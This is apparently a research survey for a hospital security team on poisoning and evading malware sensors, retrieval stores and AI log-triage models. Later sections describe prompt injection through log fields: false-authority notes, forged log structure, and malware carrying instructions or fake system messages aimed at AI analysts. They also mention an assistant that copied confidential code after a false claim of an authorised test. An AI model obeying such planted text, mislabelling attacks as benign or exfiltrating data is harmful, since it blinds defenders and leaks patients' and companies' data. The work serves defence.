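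The researchers collected about 241,000 Windows files, labelled the altered ones with 13 antivirus engines and retrained eight kinds of sensor. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets. On average, the sensors misclassified 92% of the targets with 100 altered copies per target, and 56% with five. The sensors' average F1 on clean test files, which had been 97.4%, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

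Yang and colleagues also tested six published defences against poisoning, and the attack still succeeded on 82% to 87% of the targets. Most of these defences look for unusual training examples, but the altered copies closely resemble ordinary files.

The experiment put the copies straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to upload them somewhere and hope that the sensor's developer collected them. On VirusTotal, the attack was better at making harmless files look malicious than at making malware look harmless. Altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 26, well above the ten or so that dataset builders often treat as proof of malware. Altered malware fell from 52 detections to 29, so it would still have been labelled as malware. The more immediate danger for the hospital is therefore a sensor that learns to flag legitimate software, such as the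 wards' medication program.

### False material in a reference store

Language models usually look up information about new threats. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store for the passages most similar to a question and adds them to the model's input. *Advancing Autonomous Incident Response* (Tellache, Amara Korba and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for SOCs. The system splits public reports about attack groups into passages, finds those closest to an alert, adds results from VirusTotal and asks GPT-4o for a response plan.

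The researchers tried it on 100 real alerts from their company and ten simulated ones. Among other things, they measured whether the retrieved material supported the plan. This is a sensible test for invented answers, but a plan that faithfully followed a false report would pass it. Jia and colleagues point out that when a model searches repeatedly, a false passage found early can steer later searches.

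Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied when security agents, which are language models that can search, run commands and act on the results, believe false reference material. The agents worked on hacking puzzles, each with a flaw to find and exploit, and could consult a store of 8,651 write-ups of earlier problems. For each puzzle, the researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes writing a false write-up that gave a plausible but wrong account of how some piece of software behaves. In some tests they gave it directly to the model, and in others they added it to the store, removed correct write-ups where necessary and let the agent search. They counted the agent as deceived only if its strategy depended on the false claim.

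When no other write-up competed with the false one, every model in the comparison adopted it every time. Claude did so in all five puzzles it was tested on, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine of theirs. Some agents dismissed a real flaw. Others pursued one that did not exist, or found the right flaw but attacked it in a way that could not work. Of these errors, dismissing a real flaw is the most similar to a triage model closing a genuine alert.

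Agents rejected false claims that they could check against the source code in front of them. When the code did not settle the matter, newer models sometimes used their own knowledge to reject a claim that older models had believed. The claims that agents nearly always believed were about outside software whose behaviour they could observe only by running it or inspecting the exact version, and none of the agents tried to do either.

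Tests on eleven real vulnerabilities showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging program. It accepted seven of the eight false claims about vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. The eighth was about the database Redis. An earlier model had accepted that claim, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about Redis to reject it. Today's models have still more knowledge, but training can't teach a model about flaws discovered after its training data ends.

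Park and colleagues categorized the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the model had adopted the claim, so the clean split between categories is weaker evidence about future cases than it appears. Their agents were also attacking software, and a triage model with access to the hospital's logs might have either more or less evidence against a false report than they did.

When Park and colleagues instructed the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not, adoption fell from 100% to about zero in the five puzzles they tried, all of which gave the agent source code to check. Retrieving several documents also reduced adoption substantially, provided that the store contained correct ones. Both defences rely on existing evidence, so they are weakest in the first days after a disclosure. The researchers did not test attackers who plant several agreeing write-ups or imitate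 a vendor's advisory.

Jia and colleagues' authority score improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases on a standard set of general questions, with one to five false documents planted for each question.

For the hospital, this suggests labeling every stored passage with its source and permitted use, so that the triage model receives them together. If the model's advice depends mainly on a claim it cannot check, Park and colleagues recommend that the system look for more evidence or ask a person. The model could verify from the logs that a ward computer contacted the update server, but it should attribute the claim that an intruder controls the server to a single blog, because it could not verify that part.

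### Checks before a model uses new data

Researchers have spent far more effort on attacking reference stores than on protecting them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 works. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 describe attacks that begin by tampering with stored material, but only 4 of the 56 mainly about defences protect the material itself. Few defences were tested against an attacker who knew about them. Much of the procedure below is therefore engineering judgement, informed by what the attacks achieved.

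New items should first go into a quarantine area that the retraining software does not read. Closing an alert as genuine should not automatically release them, because an analyst may decide that something looks like an attack without having verified it. The hospital's forms can have separate fields for these two judgements.

Yang and colleagues recommend extra checks, such as running the file in a sandbox, when antivirus engines disagree or a label changes abruptly. Their VirusTotal results suggest that this would catch many altered files. The altered files averaged 26 and 29 detections, which is in the range where engines disagree, while the originals averaged 0 and 52. However, they did not test the check, and many unaltered files also fall in that range.

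Waiting means the sensor learns about new attacks later. A delay of a few weeks may be acceptable for training data, but reports lose much of their value in that time. The platform could show reports to analysts immediately and keep them out of the triage model's automatic decisions until someone has checked them.

No single source should supply more than a small share of the training data. In Shafee and colleagues' experiment, the first 4,500 false texts made up 29% of the "security" labels. With a limit of 5% per source, the attacker would have needed at least six sources to reach that share. An attacker can easily create six social media accounts, so each source that the hospital has vetted should have its own limit, and all unvetted accounts should share a single limit.

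Limiting the share of training data that each source can supply does almost nothing against a targeted attack. The 100 altered copies of one file made up only 0.06% of Yang and colleagues' training data, so a source allowed to supply 1% could attack 16 files. Grouping nearly identical files and counting each group as one example would address this more directly. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number or weight of similar files, but they have not tested that either.

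The hospital needs a trusted test set of examples that outsiders had no chance to supply. These could include incidents it has fully investigated, attacks staged by its own testers and software obtained directly from its suppliers. The hospital must never train the model on these examples or automatically add alerts confirmed in daily work to the set. Otherwise, the same false labels could end up in both the training data and the test set, and the model would score well by repeating them.

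A small test set will not reveal gradual damage. Recall fell from 0.93 to 0.90 over the first three rounds of Shafee and colleagues' experiment. In a test with 200 genuine warnings, that drop would mean 20 missed warnings instead of 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Before each release, the hospital should run the old and new models on the trusted test set. The choice of old model affects how soon a gradual decline is caught. In Shafee and colleagues' experiment, the second and third rounds each lowered F1 by about 0.015. A rule that blocked any release whose F1 was more than 0.02 below the previous version's would have passed both, and would have first blocked a release in the fourth round, after 6,000 false texts. Applying the same limit against the first-round model would have blocked the third release, after 4,500 false texts, which is still late.

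Neither rule would have detected Yang and colleagues' attack, which hardly changed the average. The hospital should also check each file that the two models classify differently, and keep a list of files that every release must classify correctly. The list should include the medication program, its updater, and samples of malware that has hit other hospitals. It protects only the files on it, but an attacker who wants to disrupt the wards has a limited choice of software to target.

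### Retraction and rollback

Some false material will get through, and the hospital will then need records to find everything it affected. The records need to include each item's source, its arrival date and the name of whoever approved it. The hospital also needs dated copies of the training data, the reference store and every model it has released. For each automated decision, the log should list the model version and the indicators and passages the model received.

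Suppose the supplier proves in June that the April report about its update server was false. STIX lets a publisher mark an object as revoked, but that only stops compliant tools from relying on the object. The hospital still has to search its logs for anything it blocked, computers it isolated and alerts it closed because of the report. It should also look for summaries that a language model wrote from the report, since these may be stored as separate documents in the reference store, and tell any partner it sent a sighting to. If the report had been a false all-clear, the hospital should first review the alerts it closed because of it, since one of them might belong to an attack still in progress.

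*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to trace a wrong answer back to the text that caused it. The system starts with a question and an answer that a user has reported as wrong. It retrieves the five most relevant passages and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer. It removes those that do, then searches again until it has five passages that do not. On three collections of general questions and against three kinds of attack, it classified at least 97.4% of the passages correctly. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the attackers knew the method and added text to mislead it.

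The method finds the passages behind an answer, but someone must first discover that the answer is wrong. It also doesn't work on attacks meant to cause random errors rather than a chosen answer. If the same wrong answer comes back after those passages are removed, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was the cause. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a newer method, TRACE, that outperformed theirs and doesn't need anyone to report a wrong answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) uses a log of what the model retrieved to narrow the search to the responsible words within a passage. All of this work concerns question answering, and a hospital would still need its own software to connect a bad passage to a blocked domain.

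Repairing a trained sensor is harder. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining from scratch. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on poisoned image classifiers and found that their success varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting, even though the testers knew exactly which examples were false. A hospital will often know only some of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, developed an unlearning method for that situation. They note that full retraining also fails there because the undiscovered examples poison the new model again.

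The safer course is to go back to a model from before the first false item arrived and retrain it on data that the hospital has checked again. Until the retraining is finished, the old model will miss recent attacks, so the hospital may need to run it alongside hand-written rules that detect them. Many sensors that update continuously keep a small set of old examples and train on it again at each update so that they can still detect earlier attacks. As *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains, one false label in that set affects every later update, so the hospital has to restore the set along with the model.

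Restoring clean data requires a copy made before the first false item entered the data. An attacker may plant that item a year before anyone notices, in which case a hospital that keeps only three months of copies will have no clean version to restore.

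## Making learned sensors harder to evade

A sensor trained on clean data can still misclassify a file that an attacker has altered to evade it, as the finance clerk's attachment may have been.

### Changes that keep a program working

Much of the research on evasion began with images, where an attacker can change a model's answer by altering many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Defences for images therefore usually assume that the total change is small. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that this assumption fails for malware, because the victim never looks at a program's bytes. An attacker can double the size of a file without making it less useful. But programs limit the attacker in a way that images don't, because changing a single instruction may stop a program from running.

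*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the altered program must still do its harm, it must look plausible to someone who inspects it, and the change must survive any processing before the sensor scores the file. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that some malware has no altered version that both still works and evades a given detector.

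The easiest way for an attacker to meet these conditions is to add harmless content, which leaves the malicious part intact. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites an experiment in which added content lowered a PDF detector's scores for malicious files from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Removing content is riskier for the attacker, because the suspicious part may be one the attack needs, such as the code that steals passwords.

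An attacker can also target a learned component other than the malware sensor. Gmail uses a model to identify each attachment's file type and send it to a suitable scanner, because running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) showed that changing a few bytes could make this model misidentify a malicious file, which might then never reach the scanner that would have recognised it.

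### Features that are expensive to change

Most malware sensors first reduce a file to measurements called features, such as its size or the number of Windows functions it uses. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to manipulate without the malware's source code. For example, standard tools can add to the list of functions a program imports, but shortening it usually requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. The researchers compared these features with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand. They ran eight automated attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malware files that the classifier had detected.

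They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the curve that plots a sensor's detection rate against its false-positive rate. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Classifier | Features | AUC | Files that withstood all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | EMBER | 0.962 | 81.0% |
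| Random forest | 40 chosen | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | EMBER | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 40 chosen | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | EMBER | 0.886 | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 40 chosen | 0.837 | 93.5% |

The 40 features made every classifier much harder to evade but somewhat less accurate. An attacker with the source code, or with more than a minute, would probably do better than these attacks.

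Sensors that use features of a file's structure also cope better than sensors that learn from raw bytes when harmless software comes from an unfamiliar toolchain (the compilers and other tools that build a program). Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained both kinds on 184,103 Windows files. MalConv learned from the bytes, and the other model used EMBER features, which describe structure. On harmless software from familiar toolchains, MalConv had an AUC of 0.999993 and detected 99.92% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Canale then tested both models with harmless programs from a Microsoft toolchain that was absent from the training data. MalConv's AUC fell only to 0.958, but it detected no malware at any false-positive limit of 1% or below. The structural model kept an AUC of 0.9996 and a detection rate of 99.2%.

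A detector can have a high AUC and still catch no malware at a usable false positive rate. If 4% of harmless files score above every malicious file and the other 96% score below all of them, the AUC is 0.96. Keeping false positives at 1% requires a threshold that only a quarter of that 4% exceed, and all the malware falls below it. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce more alerts than a SOC could handle.

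MalConv had partly learned to recognise toolchains instead of malicious code. Canale found similar shortcuts on other systems. In the Mac data, 65% of the training malware used a format that packs versions for two kinds of processor into one file, and none of the harmless programs did. A model that read only file headers scored 0.999 in validation. When the format's share of new malware fell to 17%, the model's AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. An attacker who knew this could evade the model by building malware for only one kind of processor.

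Deliberate padding harmed detection less than the unfamiliar toolchain did. Canale appended data to 1,000 malware files that MalConv had detected. Random data never changed the verdict, and data from harmless programs changed it at most 1% of the time. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, evaded detection with 2.6% of the files by adding 1 KB and with 16.8% by adding 10 KB, which is still trivial to add.

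### Scores that cannot fall when content is added

Padding malware with harmless content works when that content can cancel out evidence of malice. Suppose a sensor gives a password-stealing function 5 points, subtracts 1 point for each ordinary feature and flags any file with a total above zero. An attacker can add five ordinary features to bring the total to zero, and the malware passes. If the sensor instead uses the highest score of any single feature, the file keeps its 5 points however many ordinary features the attacker adds.

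Herzog and colleagues built an Android malware detector, MalSets, on this principle. It represents each feature as a list of numbers, keeps the highest value in each position and combines those values using weights that are never negative. For an app with features S and any added features o, the score f then satisfies

f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S)

A detected app therefore stays detected after any addition, even if the attacker knows the whole model. Gimenez and colleagues prove more generally that if an attacker's changes can only increase features, and increasing a feature never lowers the score, no such change can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. Many common features fail the first condition. For example, the proportion of a file made up of a particular byte falls when someone adds other bytes.

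Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating them with 400 newly labelled apps a month. The white-box attacker could add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each app.

| Detector | F1 without an attack | Detected malware that then evaded |
|---|---|---|
| DRMD, the most accurate earlier detector | 0.436 | 100% |
| The new design without the restriction on weights | 0.481 | 96.5% |
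| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% |
| MonoGBT, an earlier detector whose score cannot fall | 0.239 | 0% |

Protecting against additions reduced the new design's F1 by about a fifth, because harmless features can no longer lower a score. For example, the ordinary features of a legitimate remote-support tool cannot offset the several functions it shares with spyware. The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker may still lower the score by removing or disguising a malicious feature. The design also does not protect against poisoned training data.

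### Training on altered files

Adversarial training adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data. In its general form, it solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training file, y is its correct label, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions the defender considers possible. L measures how wrong the classifier f is, and θ is the classifier's parameters. The inner step searches for the altered version that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce that error.

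The result of adversarial training depends heavily on Δ(x), the set of changes the simulated attacker can make to an input x. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* that an unrestricted simulated attacker may produce nonsensical data, which makes the classifier too pessimistic. If the set is too narrow, the classifier is not prepared for changes the defender left out.

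McFadden and colleagues measured the second problem on seven Android detectors. Their attack software, REPLICANT, learns a general strategy for altering apps. After the detectors had trained against REPLICANT for 15 rounds, it succeeded with 9.9% of the malware, and an older attack that they had not trained against succeeded with 16.3%. When the detectors trained only against the older attack, REPLICANT succeeded 62.4% of the time, probably because the older attack kept using the same few changes. Training against REPLICANT lowered the average F1 on ordinary apps in the first month from 0.804 to 0.748.

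The researchers then repeated the training with only half of the available code fragments. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. The hospital should therefore ask a vendor which kinds of change its adversarial training included, and how the product performed against other kinds.

### Several models

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several models. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are ensembles of many small decision trees, yet Herzog and colleagues' white-box attacker evaded both every time. The attacker can target the combined score directly, so adding more trees of the same kind offers little protection.

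Models of different kinds do better, though they make some of the same mistakes. McFadden and colleagues altered malware until it evaded one detector, then tried it on others with a different type of classifier, different features and training data from a different period. It evaded them 41.3% of the time, so a second detector would have caught more than half of the files that got past the first. When REPLICANT could submit up to 20 versions to the second detector and received only a pass or fail result for each, its success rate rose to 73.0%. A second detector therefore helps the hospital more if outsiders cannot test files against it.

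The second detector can also add false positives. If either of two detectors can raise an alert, and each has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, together they could produce up to 200 false alerts per 100,000 harmless files. Requiring both to agree would reduce that number, but an attacker would then need to evade only one.

### Guarantees for small changes

Certified robustness provides a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict on a particular file. Most such proofs for malware sensors use randomised smoothing. In one version, from *RS-Del* (2023), the software makes many copies of a file, deletes random bytes from each, classifies all the copies and takes a vote. Many copies will have lost the bytes that the attacker changed, so a small edit can shift the vote only by a limited amount. If the winning verdict's lead is larger than that amount, no edit within the limit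 can change the result.

According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), random deletion achieved a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. This means that for 91% of the test files, the verdict was correct and inserting, deleting or replacing up to 128 bytes in total could not change it. A small chance of error remains because the software estimates the vote from a sample of random copies.

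Attackers can easily exceed 128 bytes. Even Canale's smaller padding attack used about eight times as many, and the 2024 paper lists several published attacks that get past this defence with larger edits. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies a similar vote to both raw-byte and tree-based sensors, but its guarantee also holds only for bounded changes. MalSets, by contrast, allows additions of any size but no removals. Smoothing also takes more computing time, because the sensor has to classify many copies of each file.

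### AI-generated malware against commercial products

The hospital will probably buy its endpoint agent. Vendors rarely publish how their sensors work, but outsiders can still test them. In 2025, a researcher trained a small open model to write malware that evades Microsoft Defender. According to Gridinsoft's *AI-Generated Malware Bypasses Microsoft Defender 8% of the Time*, the model succeeded in about 8% of attempts, compared with under 1% for commercial models without that training.

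Attacks succeeded much more often in 2026. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) tested a team of AI agents against seven endpoint products and found success rates from 13.3% to 90.0%, depending on the product and the malicious program. In *BypassGym*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked five inexpensive models to get three known attack programs past six products, and the models succeeded in 71 of 90 runs. The unmodified programs had passed in only 3 of 18 tests. Microsoft's product stopped none of its 15 runs, while Bitdefender's stopped 10.

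Yuan and colleagues repeated the successful attacks one to four weeks later, after the products had had time to update, and 62 of the 71 programs still worked. The vendors had not closed most of the gaps, although there is no sign that they had seen these files before.

The agents had help that a real attacker might lack, including a library of known techniques and a test computer running the product. Without the library, the best model's successes fell from 17 to 13 out of 18. A run also counted as successful if the product raised an alert but failed to stop the program. A SOC that investigated those alerts might have caught some of the attacks.

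Evidence from real attacks looks more reassuring but is older. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched for 405 malware samples linked to AI, some only by having "ChatGPT" in the file name. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025, and all 12 had raised alerts. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the findings in August 2026, more than a year after the data ended. The count also leaves out malware that nobody had identified or linked to AI.

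Criminals have since tried the approach used in the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* describes a test lab in which an attacker used AI coding tools to develop malware and try it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Sophos found nearly 80 modules there. The attacker's agents reported that almost all the modules worked after some revision, but the recorded test output did not clearly support this. Sophos discovered the lab because files in one of the lab's test folders raised alerts.

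The hospital should assume that a determined attacker can now get a program past its endpoint agent with fairly little effort. Better products make this harder, but the hospital also needs to detect what the program does next.

### Thresholds that drift

Sensors also get worse without any attack, because software changes. Canale trained a structural model on three months of Windows files and set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the training data. Over the following eleven months, its AUC never fell below 0.9986, but the false-positive rate reached 0.62%, or 620 false alerts per 100,000 harmless files instead of the intended 100.

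The table compares this fixed model with one that Canale retrained every month.

| Month in 2020 | False alerts per 100,000, fixed model | False alerts per 100,000, retrained | Malware detected, fixed model | Malware detected, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 350 | 340 | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| February | 620 | 30 | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| July | 60 | 190 | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| September | 100 | 120 | 96.2% | 99.5% |

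Retraining helped most with new kinds of malware, which made up 18% of the malware by July. It did not keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, and in February it reduced false alerts but caused the sensor to miss more malware. The hospital therefore has to check the threshold after each retraining.

The simplest check is to count alerts. If the hospital's computers encounter 1,000 new harmless files a day, a threshold set for a false alert rate of 0.1% should produce about 7 a week, while a rate of 0.62% would produce about 43. An increase of that size could also mean an attack is under way, so an analyst should examine some of the files before anyone raises the threshold. Drift detectors can automate part of this work, but Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) show in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that evasion and poisoning can affect these detectors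 too, in different ways from the classifier.

### Network and behaviour sensors

A sensor that monitors traffic or user activity is harder to deceive with meaningless additions, because the attacker still has to get something done. A connection must follow the rules of its protocol or the other computer will reject it. An intruder who wants to steal 50 gigabytes of patient records has to move all 50 gigabytes, but can do so over several nights. Attackers mostly evade these sensors by making an attack smaller, slower or more like ordinary work.

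Canale tested this in a simulated company with 200 employees. In the main tests, hand-written signatures found 73% of attacks, and a detector that flags unusual hours of activity found 36%. When attacks were reduced to a tenth of their normal strength, with fewer events and smaller volumes, the signatures found 44% and the other detector found 14%. The signatures also raised thousands of false alerts a day, so they would have been of little use on their own.

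Routine changes can also hide an attack. In Canale's simulation, the detection software treated a program's first run in the company as one sign of an attack, but it gave less weight to warnings that occurred often. When employees began installing 300 new harmless programs a day, it found only 5% of attacks that used a new malicious program, down from 70%. A hospital would face the same problem while replacing the software on its wards.

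As with files, it helps to measure something the attacker cannot easily change. At first, none of the simulation's detection systems that produced a manageable number of alerts detected certain kinds of bulk data theft. Canale then added a measure of how much data each account normally read from each table at each hour, and a similar one for copying between sites. With these, the recommended system found 29 of the 39 thefts, up from none, with no extra false alerts. A version that ignored the hour missed 12 of 14 large copying operations, which were hard to distinguish from nightly backups. Canale designed these measures after seeing which attacks had escaped, so they may do less well against other kinds of theft.

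Results on real data were much worse. Canale used login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US research centre, covering 58 days in which a team had staged attacks. Sensors that learned each account's normal behaviour found 37% of the attacks, but with 32,000 false alerts a day. At a limit of 100 a day, they found no attacks. The attackers' logins to unfamiliar computers resembled millions of legitimate first-time logins, and there was no second source of records to tell them apart.

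### Retraining, a second model or a sandbox

Retraining is the right response when software or malware has changed, but it takes computing time and reliable new labels, and it gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. It can also undo earlier protection. McFadden and colleagues found that ordinary updates to their hardened detectors restored accuracy on new apps but made the detectors easier to evade again. A modified update method preserved both accuracy and resistance to evasion. The hospital should therefore repeat both its accuracy tests and its evasion tests after every update.

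Adding a different kind of model is more useful than retraining against a blind spot like MalConv's. Retraining on the Microsoft toolchain might have fixed that failure, but only after someone had noticed it, whereas the structural model was accurate from the start. Canale recommends keeping a structural model alongside any raw-byte model. Structural models take little compute to run, and a disagreement between the two is a good reason to examine a file further.

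A sandbox runs a file and observes what it does, so padding the file will not by itself change the result. This takes more equipment and time than inspecting the file without running it. Some malware also checks whether it is in a sandbox and does nothing harmful there, so a run with no suspicious behavior is weaker evidence that a file is safe than suspicious behavior is that it is malicious.

The sandbox capacity the hospital needs depends on the sensor that selects the files. Canale estimates that if one new program in 1,000 is malicious, MalConv would send about 0.2% of new programs to the sandbox when the toolchains are familiar and about 30% when they are not. If the hospital sees 1,000 new programs a day, its sandbox would receive about 2 or about 300. At five minutes each, that is 10 minutes of work or 25 hours, which is more than one machine can do in a day. The hospital therefore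 needs a rule for programs waiting in the queue. It could hold an unknown attachment until the sandbox is free, but an analyst may need to check an urgent update to the medication program with the supplier instead.

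## Keeping hostile text from steering language-model analysts

The sandbox and the endpoint agents pass their findings to the triage model as text, and the attacker wrote some of that text. An attacker who can't stop the hospital from recording an attack may still be able to change how the model interprets the record.

### Why logs are an unusual case

Most indirect prompt injections have to wait for someone's model to read them, but those sent through logs do not. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that security systems record hostile requests on purpose, so the request that carries an attack also delivers the attacker's message to the model. For example, a stranger probing the hospital's appointment website for a flaw can add a sentence to the browser identification string. The log store keeps the probe and the sentence, and the triage model receives them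 together. The stranger needs neither an account nor a separate way to reach the model. The hospital can't simply discard text from strangers, because that text is the evidence.

*The Trifecta* (2025), from the security company Tenable, shows that this works on a real product. Google's Gemini Cloud Assist could explain a log entry to a cloud customer at the press of a button. Tenable's researchers sent a request with a hidden message to their own test service, and wrote the message so that it seemed to come after the end of the log field. When they asked the assistant to explain the entry, its summary included their phishing link. Users could see the message itself only if they expanded the details.

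According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), Google learned of the flaw in December 2024 and said in March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Log summaries no longer contain clickable links, which makes a misleading summary less dangerous but doesn't stop text in a log from changing the summary. Tenable thought an attacker could have used the assistant's access to a customer's cloud resources, though it demonstrated only the phishing link.

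### Forty-eight tests on one small model

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such messages succeed. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each task they generated 200 artificial entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as database injection or scanning and 80 were harmless. They added a message to every malicious entry, in one field that outsiders control.

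The researchers wrote four kinds of message. The first directly ordered the model to ignore its instructions, and the second disguised that order as encoded data. The third falsely claimed authority, for example in a note supposedly from a SOC administrator saying that the entry was already approved. The fourth forged the log's structure by imitating the end of the log and adding an invented verdict.

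They tested each kind of message with no defence and with three simple ones. The first, marked fields, put every log field between tags, and the model's instructions described the contents as untrusted data. The second also used a filter to remove suspicious phrases. The third combined marked fields with constrained output, which forced the answer into a fixed label or a prepared sentence. Four kinds of message, four levels of defence and three tasks make 48 combinations.

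Direct and disguised orders never made the model label a malicious entry benign. The model could evidently detect the attacks in these logs, so the other messages must have caused the failures. The table below shows how often those messages succeeded.

| Defence | Labels, false authority | Labels, forged structure | Summaries, false authority | Summaries, forged structure | Advice, false authority | Advice, forged structure |
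|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Marked fields and filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Marked fields and constrained output | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

Without a defence, false claims of authority got 82 of the 120 attacks labelled benign. Marking the fields reduced that to 18. Adding the filter raised it to 26, which could be chance, since each rate is uncertain by seven to nine percentage points. Adding constrained output instead of the filter raised it from 18 to 40, an increase too large to dismiss as chance.

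Pandey and Bhujang's explanation is that constrained output takes effect only after the model has read the false claim. A model that can write freely might mention both the attack and the supposed approval, but a model that must choose one label cannot, and the claim makes it choose "benign" more often. They did not test this explanation. They also did not combine the filter with constrained output, so nobody knows how all the measures would perform together.

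Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. The researchers counted a summary as corrupted if it followed the planted instruction, left out the attack or called the activity harmless when the log showed otherwise. Without a defence, forged structure corrupted 96% of summaries. The researchers reported that none of these contained an explicit "benign" label, although the one example they quote does. By their count, software that searched summaries for that label would have missed them all. An analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to open the log.

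Across all 48 combinations, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with constrained output. Half of the combinations used direct or disguised orders, which hardly ever worked, so a competent attacker would soon abandon them. In the other half, which used false authority or forged structure, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%.

These rates come from one old model, artificial logs and attackers who never adjusted their messages, and current models may do much better. The researchers also give no results for the 80 harmless entries, so a defence that made the model call ordinary traffic malicious would have looked like an improvement. False claims of authority still work on some deployed systems. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a 2026 report from Mandiant, Google's incident response business,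 whose testers told a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The assistant then copied confidential code to an account the testers controlled. The testers were talking to it directly, which is easier than working through a log field.

How much a given success rate matters depends on how many times the attacker must fool the model. Suppose an intrusion leaves five log entries, the model labels each one separately, and the message in each has a 68% chance of success. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would hide all five only 15% of the time. If each message instead had a 15% chance, the attacker would hide all five less than once in 10,000 attempts. Similar messages tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chances are higher, but labeling entries separately still helps the hospital. When the model writes one summary of all five entries,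 a single successful message may be enough to hide them all.

### A simulated analyst

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that imitated a language model's answers using success rates from earlier research. The program costs nothing to run and gives the same result every time. It predicted that direct orders would get 92% of undefended malicious logs labelled benign, but the real figure was zero.

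The simulation's predictions of attack success were off by an average of 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for advice. Predicting zero success for every attack would have been off by only about 13, 26 and 13 points. The researchers still find the simulation useful for checking that test software runs. But the hospital has to attack its own triage model to learn whether it is safe, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

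### Text aimed at AI analysts in real malware

Malware authors have begun to write messages for AI analysts too. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a half-finished program to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in it that told any model reading the code to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the program to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. Direct orders like this one also failed in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

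A year later, a more elaborate attempt appeared in a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links the program with high confidence to North Korean-aligned activity. The program contained 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures. Its author formatted them like the text that analysis software puts around a sample, apparently to make the model respond as if its own tools had broken down and stop early or refuse to continue.

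SentinelLABS examined the code but reported no test of the messages on a model, so its report is evidence of the malware author's intent, not of the messages' effect. But a machine-written summary in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) states as fact that the malware makes AI tools misinterpret or abandon their analysis. The conventional scanners on VirusTotal missed the program, but the fake messages can't explain that because those scanners don't follow written instructions.

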